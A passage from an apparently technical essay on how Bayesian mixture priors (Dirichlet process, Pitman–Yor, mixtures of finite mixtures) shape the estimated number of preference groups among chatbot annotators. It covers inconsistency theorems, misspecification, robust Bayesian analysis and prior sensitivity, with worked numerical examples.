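
| People | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 27.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 38.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 61.5 |

For large samples, the expected number of clusters grows slowly but without limit, roughly as α log n (Vicentini and Jermyn, 2025, *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*). Ten times as many people add about 2.3α clusters.

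The prior is also concentrated fairly tightly around these expected numbers. For 1,000 people, the standard deviation is 2.4 clusters if α is 1 and 4.6 clusters if α is 5. Setting α to 1 therefore all but rules out 20 clusters before seeing any data, and setting it to 5 all but rules out 10, even though the analyst never specifies a number of groups.

### A few large groups and many tiny ones

If α is 1, the expected number of clusters with exactly j members is 1/j. So of the 7.5 clusters expected among 1,000 people, about 2.9 have ten members or fewer and about 2.3 have more than a hundred. There is a 69% chance that one cluster contains more than half of the people.

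Changing α changes how many clusters to expect, but not how evenly people are divided among a given number of clusters. Miller and Harrison (2013) show in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* that, given the number of clusters, the probability of the sizes s_1, s_2, … is proportional to 1/(s_1 × s_2 × …), which doesn't depend on α. Very unequal sizes are the most probable because their product is smallest. If 100 people form exactly two clusters, there is a 59% chance that the smaller one has at most ten members and only an 8% chance that the split is between 40/60 and 60/40.

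An analyst who uses this prior therefore assumes that minorities exist, perhaps many of them, but that each is tiny. This assumption suits a population with one dominant taste and some unusual ones, but is a poor fit for a population split into two groups of similar size. Enough answers from each person would still outweigh the prior.

The presumption also makes a small cluster hard to interpret. Five people in a cluster may share a rare taste, or they may have answered carelessly in similar ways. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) warns that reward models can underrepresent minority groups or treat them as noise. Miller and Harrison report that researchers often delete tiny clusters before counting, because Dirichlet-process mixtures tend to produce spurious ones. Doing this with preference data could also remove real minorities.

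### The cost of opening a new group

The number of groups also depends on the prior for the groups' parameters, which describes what a new group might want before anyone has joined it. To compute the probability that someone belongs in a new group, the algorithm averages how well the group's possible preferences fit that person's answers, weighted by this prior.

Suppose a questionnaire measures people's liking for formality with a standard error of 1. Everybody so far belongs to a group centred on 0, and a newcomer scores 5. Let the prior for a new group's centre be a normal distribution around 0. If its standard deviation is 1, the probability density of a score of 5 in a new group is only 0.0005, because a group centred that far out is very unlikely. A standard deviation of 5 raises the density to 0.048, but a standard deviation of 100 lowers it to 0.004, because most of the prior's probability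 is then on centres far from 5. The odds that the newcomer belongs to a new group are therefore twelve times lower under the very wide prior than under the moderate one.

Analysts often choose a wide prior to stay neutral, but here it suppresses new groups. *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* describes the mechanism and reports the same rise and fall in the number of clusters in real astronomical data.

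When people choose between two answers, a very large reward gap and a moderately large one predict almost the same choices. Suppose the prior for a new group's reward gap is normal around 0, and a newcomer judges the same pair of answers ten times. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 makes choosing the formal answer seven times out of ten about six times less probable in a new group, and choosing it all ten times about thirteen times more probable. This is because the wide prior gives three quarters of new groups a gap of more than 3 in one direction or the other, and at that size people pick their favourite at least 95% of the time. A wide prior on rewards therefore makes new clusters less likely for people with mild preferences and more likely for people with firm ones.

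### Faster growth, or none

The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter to the seating rule, a discount d between 0 and 1. If there are already t clusters, person i joins a cluster of c people with probability (c − d)/(α + i − 1) and starts a new one with probability (α + dt)/(α + i − 1). Each existing cluster therefore makes further clusters more likely. When d is 0, the process is the same as the Dirichlet process.

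With a positive discount d, the number of clusters grows like n^d instead of log n. For an α of 1 and a discount of 0.5, the expected number is 69 for 1,000 people and 224 for 10,000, compared with 7.5 and 9.8 under the Dirichlet process. About half of the 69 clusters contain one person. To use this prior, an analyst would need to believe that tastes are endlessly varied and that many people share theirs with no one else in the sample.

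A negative discount has the opposite effect. If α equals N times the size of the discount, the probability of a new cluster shrinks as clusters accumulate and reaches zero once there are N of them, so the model is an ordinary mixture with N components.

A mixture of finite mixtures goes one step further and treats the number of components as unknown. Its prior has three steps:

1. Draw the number of components, K, from a prior on the whole numbers.
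2. Draw the K population shares from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with setting γ.
3. Assign each person to a component at random, in proportion to the shares.

Miller and Harrison (2015) show that this model also has a seating rule. A newcomer joins a cluster of c people with probability proportional to c + γ, so a small cluster attracts people more easily than under the Dirichlet process. The chance of a new cluster also falls faster. If γ is 1, it eventually falls roughly like 1/i² instead of 1/i, so new clusters stop appearing and their number settles at K. This difference affects whether the inferred number of clusters converges on the true number.

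The mixture of finite mixtures also tends to produce more balanced groups than the Dirichlet process. If γ is 1 and 100 people form two clusters, every split from 1/99 to 99/1 is equally likely. The smaller cluster then has at most ten members with probability 20%, compared with 59% under the Dirichlet process, and the probability of a split between 40/60 and 60/40 is 21%, compared with 8%.

### Components are not clusters

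Comparing these models by their priors on the number of components is misleading. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) points out that the number of components in a finite mixture, K, includes any empty ones, so it isn't comparable with the number of clusters in a Dirichlet-process mixture.

The number of clusters can be much smaller than the number of components. If γ is 1, 100 people occupy about 23 of 30 components on average. If γ is 1/30, they occupy fewer than 5, because most components have almost no share of the population. Some analysts choose a small γ on purpose. *Beyond point estimation* (2025) describes a method that caps the number of components and relies on a sparse prior to leave the surplus ones empty.

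In *Spying on the prior of the number of data clusters*, Greve, Grün and colleagues (2020) calculated what three priors from the statistical literature imply for 100 observations. Evenness in the table is the average of a measure that equals 1 when the clusters are all the same size.

| Prior | Expected clusters | Chance of a single cluster | Evenness of two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1/3 | 2.6 | 19% | 0.45 |
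| Finite mixtures, K equally likely to be 1 to 30, γ = 1 | 13.0 | 3% | 0.73 |
| Finite mixtures, K usually small, γ = 0.4/K | 1.4 | 71% | 0.51 |

An analyst who used the second prior for 100 annotators would start out expecting 13 fairly even clusters, even though this prior looks the most neutral because it gives equal probability to every number of components up to 30. Greve and colleagues present it as a warning. In the third prior, γ shrinks as K grows, and the limit as K goes to infinity is the Dirichlet process.

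### Putting a prior on α

Because α matters so much, analysts often give it a prior, usually a gamma distribution, which widens the range of plausible cluster counts. Zito, Rigon and Dunson (2023), in *Bayesian nonparametric modeling of latent partitions via Stirling-gamma priors*, note that the number of clusters roughly follows a Poisson distribution if α is fixed, and show that it approximately follows a wider negative binomial distribution under their own prior for α. For 100 people and α fixed at 1, the number of clusters has a variance of 3.6. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, keeps the expected number of clusters at five and finds gamma priors for α that give that number variances from 5 to 20.

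The data can then revise α, but only slowly. Vicentini and Jermyn's formulas imply that even if an analyst could see everyone's group without error, 1,000 people would give an estimate of α with a standard error of about 0.4 when the true value is 1. A million people would reduce that only to about 0.3, because the number of clusters carries all the information about α and grows only logarithmically with the number of people. More data therefore helps in principle, but no realistic amount makes the prior on α irrelevant.

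Some analysts give α a gamma prior with both parameters near zero because they want it to have little influence on the results. Vicentini and Jermyn prove that as the parameters approach zero, the prior probability of a single cluster approaches 100%. With both parameters at 0.01, α still averages 1, but the chance that 1,000 people form one cluster is about 94%, so the prior strongly favors no differences between groups.

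Even with a prior on α, the analyst can't choose the number of clusters and their balance separately. In Lee's example with 50 units, a prior that implies about five clusters also gives a randomly chosen unit a 50% chance of belonging to a component that holds more than half of the population. Cutting that chance to 25% raises the expected number of clusters to 7.5. An analyst who expects five groups of similar size can't express that belief with a Dirichlet process.

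Lee disagrees with Vicentini and Jermyn about how to choose the prior on α. Lee asks analysts how many clusters they expect in a sample of a given size, then chooses a gamma distribution that matches their answer. Zito and colleagues make this easier with their Stirling-gamma distribution, whose parameters directly set the expected number of clusters in a sample of a chosen size. Vicentini and Jermyn object that this makes the prior depend on the sample size. An analyst who expects five clusters among 100 people, and would also expect five among 10,000, gets two different priors for the same population. Vicentini and Jermyn prefer to ask about the shares of the largest groups, which don't depend on the sample size.

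Lee's approach makes sense for a fixed set of schools or clinical studies, but Lee accepts that the objection is stronger when data accumulate. Preference data for chatbots usually accumulate because developers recruit more annotators and users keep voting, so for these data it is better to start with the question about shares.

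## Does more data settle the number of groups?

A larger sample does not always correct for the prior's influence on the estimated number of groups. A statistical method is consistent if its answer converges on the truth as the sample grows, provided the model's assumptions hold. Dirichlet-process mixtures with a fixed α are generally not consistent when analysts use them to count a finite number of groups.

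Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, proved this for about the simplest case possible. To apply it to preferences, suppose a questionnaire scores how much people like formality, and the scores follow a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the population has one group. The analyst fits a Dirichlet-process mixture of normal clusters, knows their standard deviation, and gives each cluster's centre a standard normal prior. The analyst's only mistake is assuming that the population has infinitely many components. As the number of people grows, the posterior probability that they form one cluster goes to 0, whatever the value of α.

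### Why surplus clusters survive

To see why, compare a grouping that puts all n people in one cluster with a grouping that puts one particular person alone and everybody else together. Under the seating rule, the second grouping is α/(n − 1) times as probable as the first. With 1,001 people and an α of 1, that is one in a thousand. But any of the n people could be the one who sits alone, so the total odds of such a split are

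n × α/(n − 1) ≈ α.

These odds stay near α no matter how many people take part.

The scores don't rule out these splits either. A new cluster predicts a score of 0 only 0.71 times as well as the existing cluster, but it predicts a score of 3 about 6.7 times as well. This ratio averages exactly 1 across the population, so the people who fit a new cluster better make up for those who fit it worse. Miller and Harrison show that when α is 1, one-person splits alone keep the probability of a single cluster from settling above 74%.

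Splits of other sizes make a single cluster even less likely. The total odds of splitting off some pair of people are about α/2, those of splitting off a trio are about α/3, and so on. The odds against a single cluster are therefore about α times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but slowly. The first ten terms add up to 2.9 and the first thousand to 7.5. If α is 0.1, the odds take about 12,000 terms to reach 1 to 1, so when α is small, most datasets may be too small for the problem to appear.

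In their longer paper on Pitman–Yor mixtures, Miller and Harrison extend the result to any finite number of true groups and to a wide range of component distributions. They reach a slightly weaker conclusion, that the posterior probability of the true number does not converge to 1, though it need not go to 0. The theorem covers essentially all discrete distributions. One person's choices on a fixed list of comparisons are discrete data, so using choices instead of scores doesn't avoid the problem. The one exception is a Pitman–Yor process with a negative discount, which caps the number of clusters at N. It can be consistent if N equals the true number, but setting N correctly would require already knowing the number to be estimated.

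Miller and Harrison attribute the inconsistency mostly to the prior's preference for very unequal cluster sizes, rather than to the way the expected number of clusters grows with the sample. Because of that preference, the prior barely penalizes adding one more tiny cluster to any grouping. They also regard the inconsistency as a result of misusing the model rather than a defect in it. If new tastes really do keep appearing as more people take part, a count that keeps growing is correct.

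### A prior on the number of components

A mixture of finite mixtures, by contrast, gives one-person splits lower prior odds as the number of people grows. Suppose γ, the setting that controls how evenly the population divides, is 1, and the analyst considers one component and two components equally likely in advance. The total prior odds that one person is in a group alone are then about 2/n. For 1,000 people that is about 1 to 500, compared with about 1 to 1 under a Dirichlet process with an α of 1. The formulas in Miller and Harrison's paper on these models imply that the odds shrink in proportion to n^(−γ), so the choice of γ matters. If γ is 0.1, having a thousand times as many people only halves the odds.

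This prior makes tiny false groups unlikely because it gives most of its probability to splits into sizeable groups, and enough data will count against large false groups. Suppose 1,000 people share one centre and are divided into two halves that both average 0. A model with a separate centre for each half gives the scores about 16 times less probability than a model with one centre, because its two unknown centres have to be equal by chance. With 100,000 people, it gives them about 160 times less.

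Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that mixture models with a prior on the number of components are consistent for that number under very general conditions. The prior must give every number of components some probability, unlimited data must be able to determine the number, and the components must have the right form. The proof rests on a theorem by Joseph Doob. Roughly, if unlimited data would determine a quantity, the posterior will concentrate on its true value for almost every population the prior allows. A Dirichlet process gives zero probability to populations with finitely many components, so Doob's theorem gives no guarantee for them.

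Miller and Harrison fitted both models to simulated data from three overlapping groups. As the sample grew from 50 to 1,000, the mixture of finite mixtures concentrated on three clusters, while the Dirichlet-process mixture kept adding tiny clusters and showed no sign of concentrating on any number.

Nobile's theorem doesn't help an analyst who has one anonymous choice per person, since such data don't in general identify the number of groups. The theorem also requires the formula for each group to be exactly right, which is hard to defend for any data about people.

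### When the components have the wrong form

A model is misspecified when its assumed form doesn't match the process that produced the data. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied mixtures of finite mixtures whose components are misspecified, even very slightly. They proved that as the amount of data grows, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components, or groups, goes to 0.

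The proof relies on the posterior concentrating, as data accumulate, on mixtures whose predictions are close to the true distribution. No finite mixture of the assumed components matches that distribution exactly, and mixtures of at most five components can't get closer to it than some fixed distance. The posterior probability of five or fewer components therefore goes to 0. The same argument works for any other maximum, so the inferred count eventually exceeds the true number of groups as the model's fit to the data improves.

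The theorem assumes that mixtures with enough components can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired, and that the components meet some regularity conditions, which normal components do. If the analyst caps the number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on that maximum.

Cai and colleagues tested whether a small misspecification affects the inferred number of groups. They drew data from two normal groups but replaced 1% of it with draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The inferred number of groups still rose as the sample grew. When all the data came from normal groups, the posterior concentrated on the correct number.

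The researchers found the same problem in real data on gene activity. In a dataset of 3,008 cells from the cortex and hippocampus of mice, a mixture of normal distributions fitted to 100 cells recovered the number of cell types that biologists recognise, but the estimate rose as the researchers added cells. In a dataset of 203 samples of human lung tissue, the smallest subsets gave the accepted number and larger ones overshot it. At each sample size the posterior was concentrated on a narrow range, so someone who analysed the data only once would have had no warning that the answer depended on the sample size.

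An analysis of preferences could find more groups as the sample grows, even if the population has none. Suppose people's liking for formality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a questionnaire measures each person's liking with a standard error of 1. The analyst assumes that everyone in a group has exactly the same liking. One group can't explain the spread of scores, so the model needs more. A rough calculation with the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation for comparing models, favours two groups for 200 people, three for 5,000 and four for 50,000. The population is the same each time, but a bigger sample can reveal that the previous number of groups didn't quite reproduce the curve.

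### Why choice models are almost certainly misspecified

A mixture of Bradley–Terry groups assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences, that a person's answers don't influence one another, and that choice probabilities follow the logistic curve exactly. These assumptions are very unlikely to all hold for human annotators, who get tired, remember their earlier answers and disagree a little even with people much like them. Nobody derived the logistic curve from a study of how people judge chatbot answers, and other S-shaped curves are just as plausible.

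Even a modest departure from the Bradley–Terry curve can look like a minority group. Suppose everybody has the same tastes, and answer A beats B in 73% of comparisons, as does B against C. Under Bradley–Terry, each figure implies a reward lead of about 1, so A should lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. But suppose people are less decisive about large differences than the model assumes, and choose A over C only 80% of the time. One Bradley–Terry group can't produce these three figures, but two groups can. The first group, with 81% of people, has leads of 2.2 for A over B and for B over C. The other 19% have the opposite ranking and almost always choose according to it. If each person had answered only once, an analyst would find that the two-group model fits perfectly and would infer a firm minority of 19% that doesn't exist.

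Cai and colleagues' theorem doesn't fully carry over to choice data. It requires that two different finite mixtures never predict the same data, and this condition fails if everyone answers the same short list of comparisons. Three comparisons between unrelated pairs of answers have only eight possible patterns of choices. Eight groups, each nearly always producing a different pattern, could match any set of frequencies as closely as desired, so no amount of data would require a ninth. With ten comparisons, the limit is 1,024 groups. An analyst should still expect misspecification to inflate the number of groups in choice data, but can't conclude from this theorem that the number would rise forever.

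### Can analysts repair the count?

One reply to these results is that surplus groups often contain hardly anyone. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* reviews a theorem by Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen about mixtures with more components than the population has groups. If the Dirichlet setting for the shares is less than half the number of parameters describing each component, the surplus components' shares shrink towards zero. Above that threshold, the model may instead split a real group among several identical components.

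A vanishing share doesn't guarantee a correct count. The same paper reports a simulation with three true groups, ten available components and five parameters per component, so the threshold is 2.5. The table gives the average number of clusters in the posterior.

| Sample size | Setting 0.01 | Setting 1 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
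| 20,000 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

With a setting of 1, which is below the threshold, the estimated shares moved towards the true ones as the sample grew, but the number of occupied clusters kept rising. A setting of 0.01 gave the right number of groups at every sample size, although the paper proves that this kind of model is inconsistent for any fixed setting. Someone choosing a setting without knowing the true number of groups could have reported anywhere from three to ten.

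Another possible fix is to put a prior on α. Miller and Harrison had conjectured that inconsistency could still occur with such a prior. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, showed that a prior on α can restore consistency, even in examples where every fixed α fails. The total odds of splitting off one person are about α, and with a prior, α can shrink towards zero as data accumulate. If the prior is flat near zero and everybody belongs to one cluster, the average α falls roughly as 1/log n, to about 0.13 for 1,000 people and 0.07 for a million. The odds of a surplus cluster therefore fall to zero, but far more slowly than the 2/n of a mixture of finite mixtures.

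This theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Each component must have a limited range, like a uniform distribution or a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and the ranges of different groups must not overlap. Bradley–Terry groups always overlap, because anybody may choose either answer, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The prior on α must also make large values rare enough. In an example with uniform components, Ascolani and colleagues prove consistency for gamma priors with a rate of at least 38. An exponential prior with such a rate has an average α of at most 0.026. A prior that forbids values of α above some limit also works. Ascolani and colleagues expect even a small amount of misspecification to make the number of clusters diverge again.

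Analysts can also correct the count after fitting the model. Aritra Guha, Nhat Ho and XuanLong Nguyen designed the Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm, which combines components that lie close together and removes those too small to trust. They proved that the resulting count converges to the true number, provided the analyst knows how fast the posterior converges to the true mix of groups. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* extends the guarantee to mixtures with surplus components and to some Pitman–Yor mixtures.

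The algorithm needs a tolerance for what counts as close or small. The theory determines how the tolerance should shrink as the sample grows, but the analyst must choose a constant, c, without an explicit guideline. In the simulation with three true groups, some value of c gave the right count at every sample size, while smaller values left surplus groups and larger ones could delete every group. The paper suggests trying a range of values and looking for a stretch where the count stays the same. On blood measurements from 190 people, most versions of the model had such a stretch at two groups, but one jumped from three groups to one. The number treated as true in that test was itself an estimate from an earlier mixture of finite mixtures.

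Merging doesn't reliably remove groups that exist because the components have the wrong form. In the bell-curve population, the model finds three groups among 5,000 people, and they are neither tiny nor close together because each describes a different part of the curve. Coarsened posteriors address that problem more directly by tolerating small mismatches between the model and the data.

Many analysts don't need to know the number of groups. Models that give different numbers of groups can give almost identical estimates of the data's overall distribution, or density. In Miller and Harrison's simulation with three groups, the two models' density estimates were remarkably similar even in small samples. A surplus group with 0.1% of the population can't change the predicted share of people who choose the formal answer by more than 0.1 percentage points. A developer who only wants that prediction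 can ignore the surplus group, but one who plans to write a separate style guide for each group can't.

### How large are the errors in practice?

All these theorems describe samples that grow without limit. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) examined how much the theorems matter for samples of ordinary size. They simulated four normal groups, the smallest with 1% of the population, and repeated each experiment on 50 datasets. With 10,000 observations, the Dirichlet-process mixture tended to overestimate the number of clusters, but only by a limited amount.

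Analysts usually report one representative grouping, which a summary method picks or constructs from the thousands that the fitting algorithm draws from the posterior. Chaumeny and colleagues found that this step can matter more than the inconsistency. A method based on variation of information, a measure of how much two groupings differ, returned four clusters in all 50 datasets, even where the posterior favoured a higher number. In one example, another popular method returned 161 clusters. The good summaries work because the surplus clusters are small and contain different people from one draw to the next, so these clusters mostly disappear from a representative grouping.

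Misspecification caused larger errors. The researchers refitted the data with a model that couldn't represent correlations between the two measurements, although the measurements were correlated in one of the four groups. The variation-of-information summary now usually had seven clusters, because approximating the correlated group took four. Changing the summary method didn't recover the correct number.

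They then used ten genes to reanalyse the mouse cells from Cai and colleagues' study, treating the seven known cell types as the true groups. The table shows the most probable number of components or clusters.

| Model | Correlations allowed | Correlations ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of finite mixtures | 8 | 16 |
| Dirichlet-process mixture | 8 | 18 |

Switching between the two priors changed the estimated number of groups by at most two, while restricting the form of the components roughly doubled it. An analyst with limited time would therefore do better to check whether the components fit the data than to argue about the prior on their number. Chaumeny and colleagues still recommend the mixture of finite mixtures because it has better theoretical guarantees and is no slower to fit.

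They consider the inflated results fairly easy to interpret, since the restricted model mostly split the flexible model's clusters into smaller ones. But neither model matched the known cell types closely. On the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, the flexible model scored between 0.35 and 0.38 and the restricted one between 0.33 and 0.35. Many cells were misplaced even when the number of clusters, eight, was close to the number of known types, seven. Likewise, a model could find nearly the right number of preference groups and still assign people to them poorly.

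This evidence is reassuring about the choice between priors, but it comes from normal distributions in a few dimensions. Chaumeny and colleagues tested only one kind of misspecification, in which the model was a simplified version of the truth, and didn't examine choices between pairs of answers.

### Is there a true number of preference groups?

Calling an estimate of the number of groups inconsistent assumes that there is a true number. Sometimes this is plainly reasonable. Miller and Harrison discuss a study of 216 impalas, a species of antelope with two recognised subspecies. Common impalas are abundant, but the number of black-faced impalas has fallen sharply. The two subspecies exist whether or not anyone fits a mixture model, and a method that reported five groups could mislead conservation officials.

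Some differences in what people want from a chatbot may also divide them into distinct groups. People who keep a religious dietary rule will want different recipes from those who don't, and few people fall in between. Someone who thinks preference groups are real in this sense will treat a growing count as an error and look for a better model of each group. The mouse data offer some support for this approach, because allowing correlations lowered the estimate from 16 or 18 to 8, close to the number biologists had established by other means.

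The opposing view is that a cluster is a convenient division of people, and that the right division depends on the analyst's purpose. Chaumeny and colleagues lean this way at the end of their paper, where they suggest adjustable settings that let users choose a grouping to suit their later analysis. On this view, the bell-curve population has no true number of groups to recover, but a developer can still ask how many styles to offer. Suppose each person receives the nearest of several well-placed levels of formality, and the developer measures mismatch by the squared distance between what people want and what they get. Two styles leave 36% of the mismatch that a single style would leave, three leave 19% and four leave 12%, so a developer who will accept 20% needs three styles.

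More data does settle how many styles the developer needs. The mixture model went from two groups to four as the sample grew from 200 to 50,000, but the developer would still need three styles after surveying millions of people. That number would change only if the spread of tastes turned out to be different or the developer's tolerance changed.

The two views differ most on what a developer can conclude from a model's groups. If groups are real, a developer can discover that a population contains four kinds of people and ask whether each has a fair say in how a chatbot behaves. If groups depend on the developer's purpose, one who tolerates 40% mismatch is right to choose two groups and one who tolerates 20% is right to choose three, but neither has learned how many kinds of people there are.

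Evidence can favour one view for a particular population. If the groups are real, there should be gaps between them, and their number should stay stable when the sample grows or the analyst allows more variation within each group. Biologists can also compare their clusters with cell types or subspecies already known from other evidence. Preference researchers seldom have independent evidence of what kind of person each annotator is, so for most preference data it is safer to assume that the number of groups depends partly on the purpose of the analysis.

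## How far does the estimated number of groups move when the prior moves?

Two analysts with the same data might reasonably choose different priors. Robust Bayesian analysis uses a set of reasonable priors instead of a single one and reports the range of posterior answers they give. If the range is narrow, analysts who chose different priors can still agree on the conclusion.

Suppose the observed answers are three times as probable under the two-group model as under the one-group model. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. An analyst who started with a probability of 0.2 for two groups had odds of 0.25, which become 0.75, or a posterior probability of 0.43. Someone who started at 0.8 ends at 0.92. This range is wide, but everybody who started with a probability above 0.25 now thinks two groups more likely than one. If the ratio were 100 to 1, the same priors would give a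 range from 0.96 to above 0.99.

The 3 to 1 ratio also depends on the prior within groups, because it compares the two models' average fit under that prior. Suppose the data are questionnaire scores, and the prior for each group's centre is already much wider than the range of centres that fit. Widening it by another factor of ten divides the one-group model's average fit by about 10 and the two-group model's by about 100, because the second model has two unknown centres. The ratio drops from 3 to 0.3, so the data now favour one group. If the analyst considers both versions of the within-group prior reasonable, the full range for the probability of two groups is 0.07 to 0.92.

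### How wide should the set of priors be?

A common way to build the set is ε-contamination. The analyst chooses a base prior π₀ and a number ε, such as 0.1, that expresses how much they distrust it. The set contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) π₀ + ε q,

where q can be any distribution. Take a claim such as "there are two groups". Let P be its posterior probability under the base prior, and m the average probability that the base prior gives to the data. Let M_true be the highest probability that any hypothesis agreeing with the claim gives to the data, and M_false the highest that any hypothesis contradicting it gives. The claim's posterior probability is lowest when q puts all its weight on the best-fitting hypothesis that contradicts the claim, and highest when q puts it all on the best-fitting one that agrees:

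lowest = (1 − ε)mP / [(1 − ε)m + εM_false]

highest = [(1 − ε)mP + εM_true] / [(1 − ε)m + εM_true].

In the 3 to 1 example, suppose the base prior gives each model a probability of 0.5, and the data's average probability is 1 under the one-group model and 3 under the two-group model, in some tiny unit. Then m is 2 and P is 0.75. If q can change only the probabilities of the two models, an ε of 0.1 lets P range from 0.71 to 0.79. If q can also change what the groups want, the best-fitting preferences matter instead of the averages. For example, if the data's probability is 10 units under the best single group and 200 under the best pair, P can range from 0.48 to 0.98.

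More data can make this range wider. Suppose 10,000 people all share one taste, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the base prior for a group's centre is a standard normal distribution. The scores are about 100 times as probable under the best-fitting centre as they are on average under the base prior, and two groups with nearly the same centre can fit at least as well. With an ε of 0.1, the highest posterior probability of two groups is about 0.96, even though there is only one. With a million people it is above 0.99. The q that produces this result is a spike at the best-fitting values, which nobody could have known before seeing the scores. The analyst can exclude spikes by requiring q to be smooth and fairly spread out, but that takes a further judgement about which priors are reasonable.

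In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) considered all the priors whose models lie within a small distance of the analyst's own. One of their measures of distance was total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They proved that for continuous data recorded finely enough, the posterior estimate of a quantity can take essentially any value the quantity could have, however small the distance and however large the sample. Two analysts with almost identical models could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, which they call brittleness.

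Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but object that the set contains models nobody would use. In their example, an unknown θ between 0 and 1 is the mean of a smooth distribution, and every θ is equally likely in advance. Four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 give a posterior mean of 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. Cutting notches into every distribution with θ below 0.99, so that its density is zero at the four observed points, rules out all those values of θ, even though the notches can be so narrow that the distributions hardly change. The posterior mean is then above 0.99, although four observations this low have a probability of about 10⁻³⁸ when θ is 0.99.

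An analyst could cut these notches only after seeing the data, and even then nobody would find them believable. *Brittleness and Bayesian Inference*, a longer report from the same laboratory, argues that priors which depend on the observed data like this aren't valid. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, an update on the debate, reply that they deliberately chose such a wide set of priors to find out what an analyst with only finite information can conclude from sensitivity analysis. They agree that inference is robust when a finite number of parameters describes the set of priors. It becomes brittle when the analyst imposes a finite number of constraints and leaves everything else open.

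The objection seems right for ordinary practice, since a prior should describe what someone could have believed beforehand. But the theorem shows that "close to my model" is too vague a description of the reasonable alternatives. An analyst has to say which changes are plausible, such as a different α or a wider spread of rewards.

Inferences from preference data can be brittle when each person makes many choices. Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and one choice between two answers has only two outcomes. But 30 choices have about a billion possible patterns. If these were equally likely, the patterns produced by 1,000 people would have a combined probability of about one in a million. A very small change to the model, measured in total variation, could therefore give every observed pattern zero probability, as in the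 example with notches. Assuming that people belong to a few Bradley–Terry groups prevents this, because such a model can't single out individual patterns.

### Small changes to the prior

Instead of searching a whole set of priors, an analyst can calculate how quickly the answer starts to change as the prior changes. This is called local sensitivity. Let g be the quantity of interest and ω a number that controls the prior. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)*, give the standard formula:

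d E(g | data) / dω = Cov(g, ∂ log prior / ∂ω),

where the covariance is over the posterior distribution. The derivative of the log prior shows which hypotheses gain weight when ω increases. If those hypotheses tend to have high values of g, the posterior average of g rises.

For a Dirichlet-process mixture, the formula simplifies. Under the seating rule, each cluster contributes one factor of α to the probability of a grouping, and everything else that involves α is the same for all groupings of n people. The derivative of the log prior with respect to α is therefore t/α minus a constant, where t is the number of clusters. The expected number of clusters then rises with α at a rate equal to the posterior covariance of t with t/α, which is the posterior variance of t divided by α. If α is 1 and the posterior standard deviation of t is 2, raising α to 1.1 adds about 0.4 clusters. If the standard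 deviation is 0.1, it adds only about 0.001. A small change to α therefore matters mainly when the data leave the number of clusters uncertain.

The slope formula can be inaccurate for large changes in the prior. In the 3 to 1 example, the posterior probability of two groups starts at 0.75, and the formula gives a slope of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, for each unit of the prior log-odds. Moving the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the log-odds by 1.39. Extending that slope in a straight line gives an impossible posterior of 1.01, while the correct value is 0.92.

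### Flowers, genes and thrushes

Giordano and colleagues tested how well local sensitivity works for Dirichlet-process mixtures on three real datasets. These datasets, like the galaxy dataset discussed below, contain physical or genetic measurements, not preferences. Several measurements of a flower can give much more information about its group than one choice between two answers gives about a person's. So these experiments can show how priors and counts interact, but the effects may be quite different in size for preference data.

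The researchers used variational Bayes, a fast method that replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. They calculated how quickly this approximation changes as the prior moves away from its original setting, extrapolated linearly, and compared the prediction with a full refit. On the largest problem, a refit took 20 to 30 seconds. The sensitivity calculation took about 3 seconds, after which each new value of α took about a thousandth of a second.

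They also changed the beta distribution that determines how much of the stick to break off, letting its density at each point rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.7 before rescaling it to a total of 1. To choose among these changes, they computed an influence function, which shows where extra prior density would raise or lower the quantity of interest. According to the straight-line approximation, the worst-case change raises the density as far as allowed wherever the influence is positive and lowers it wherever the influence is negative.

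The first dataset contains four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers, which belong to three species. Raising α from 0.1 to 4 increased the prior expected number of clusters from 1.5 to 15, but the posterior expected number stayed close to three. Even the worst-case change to the beta distribution, which produced an oddly shaped prior, had little effect. But Giordano and colleagues' predictions of how many clusters another 150 flowers would contain ranged from 3.0 to 5.6. The measurements determine which groups these flowers belong to, but they provide less information about rare groups that the sample might have missed, so the prior still matters for those.

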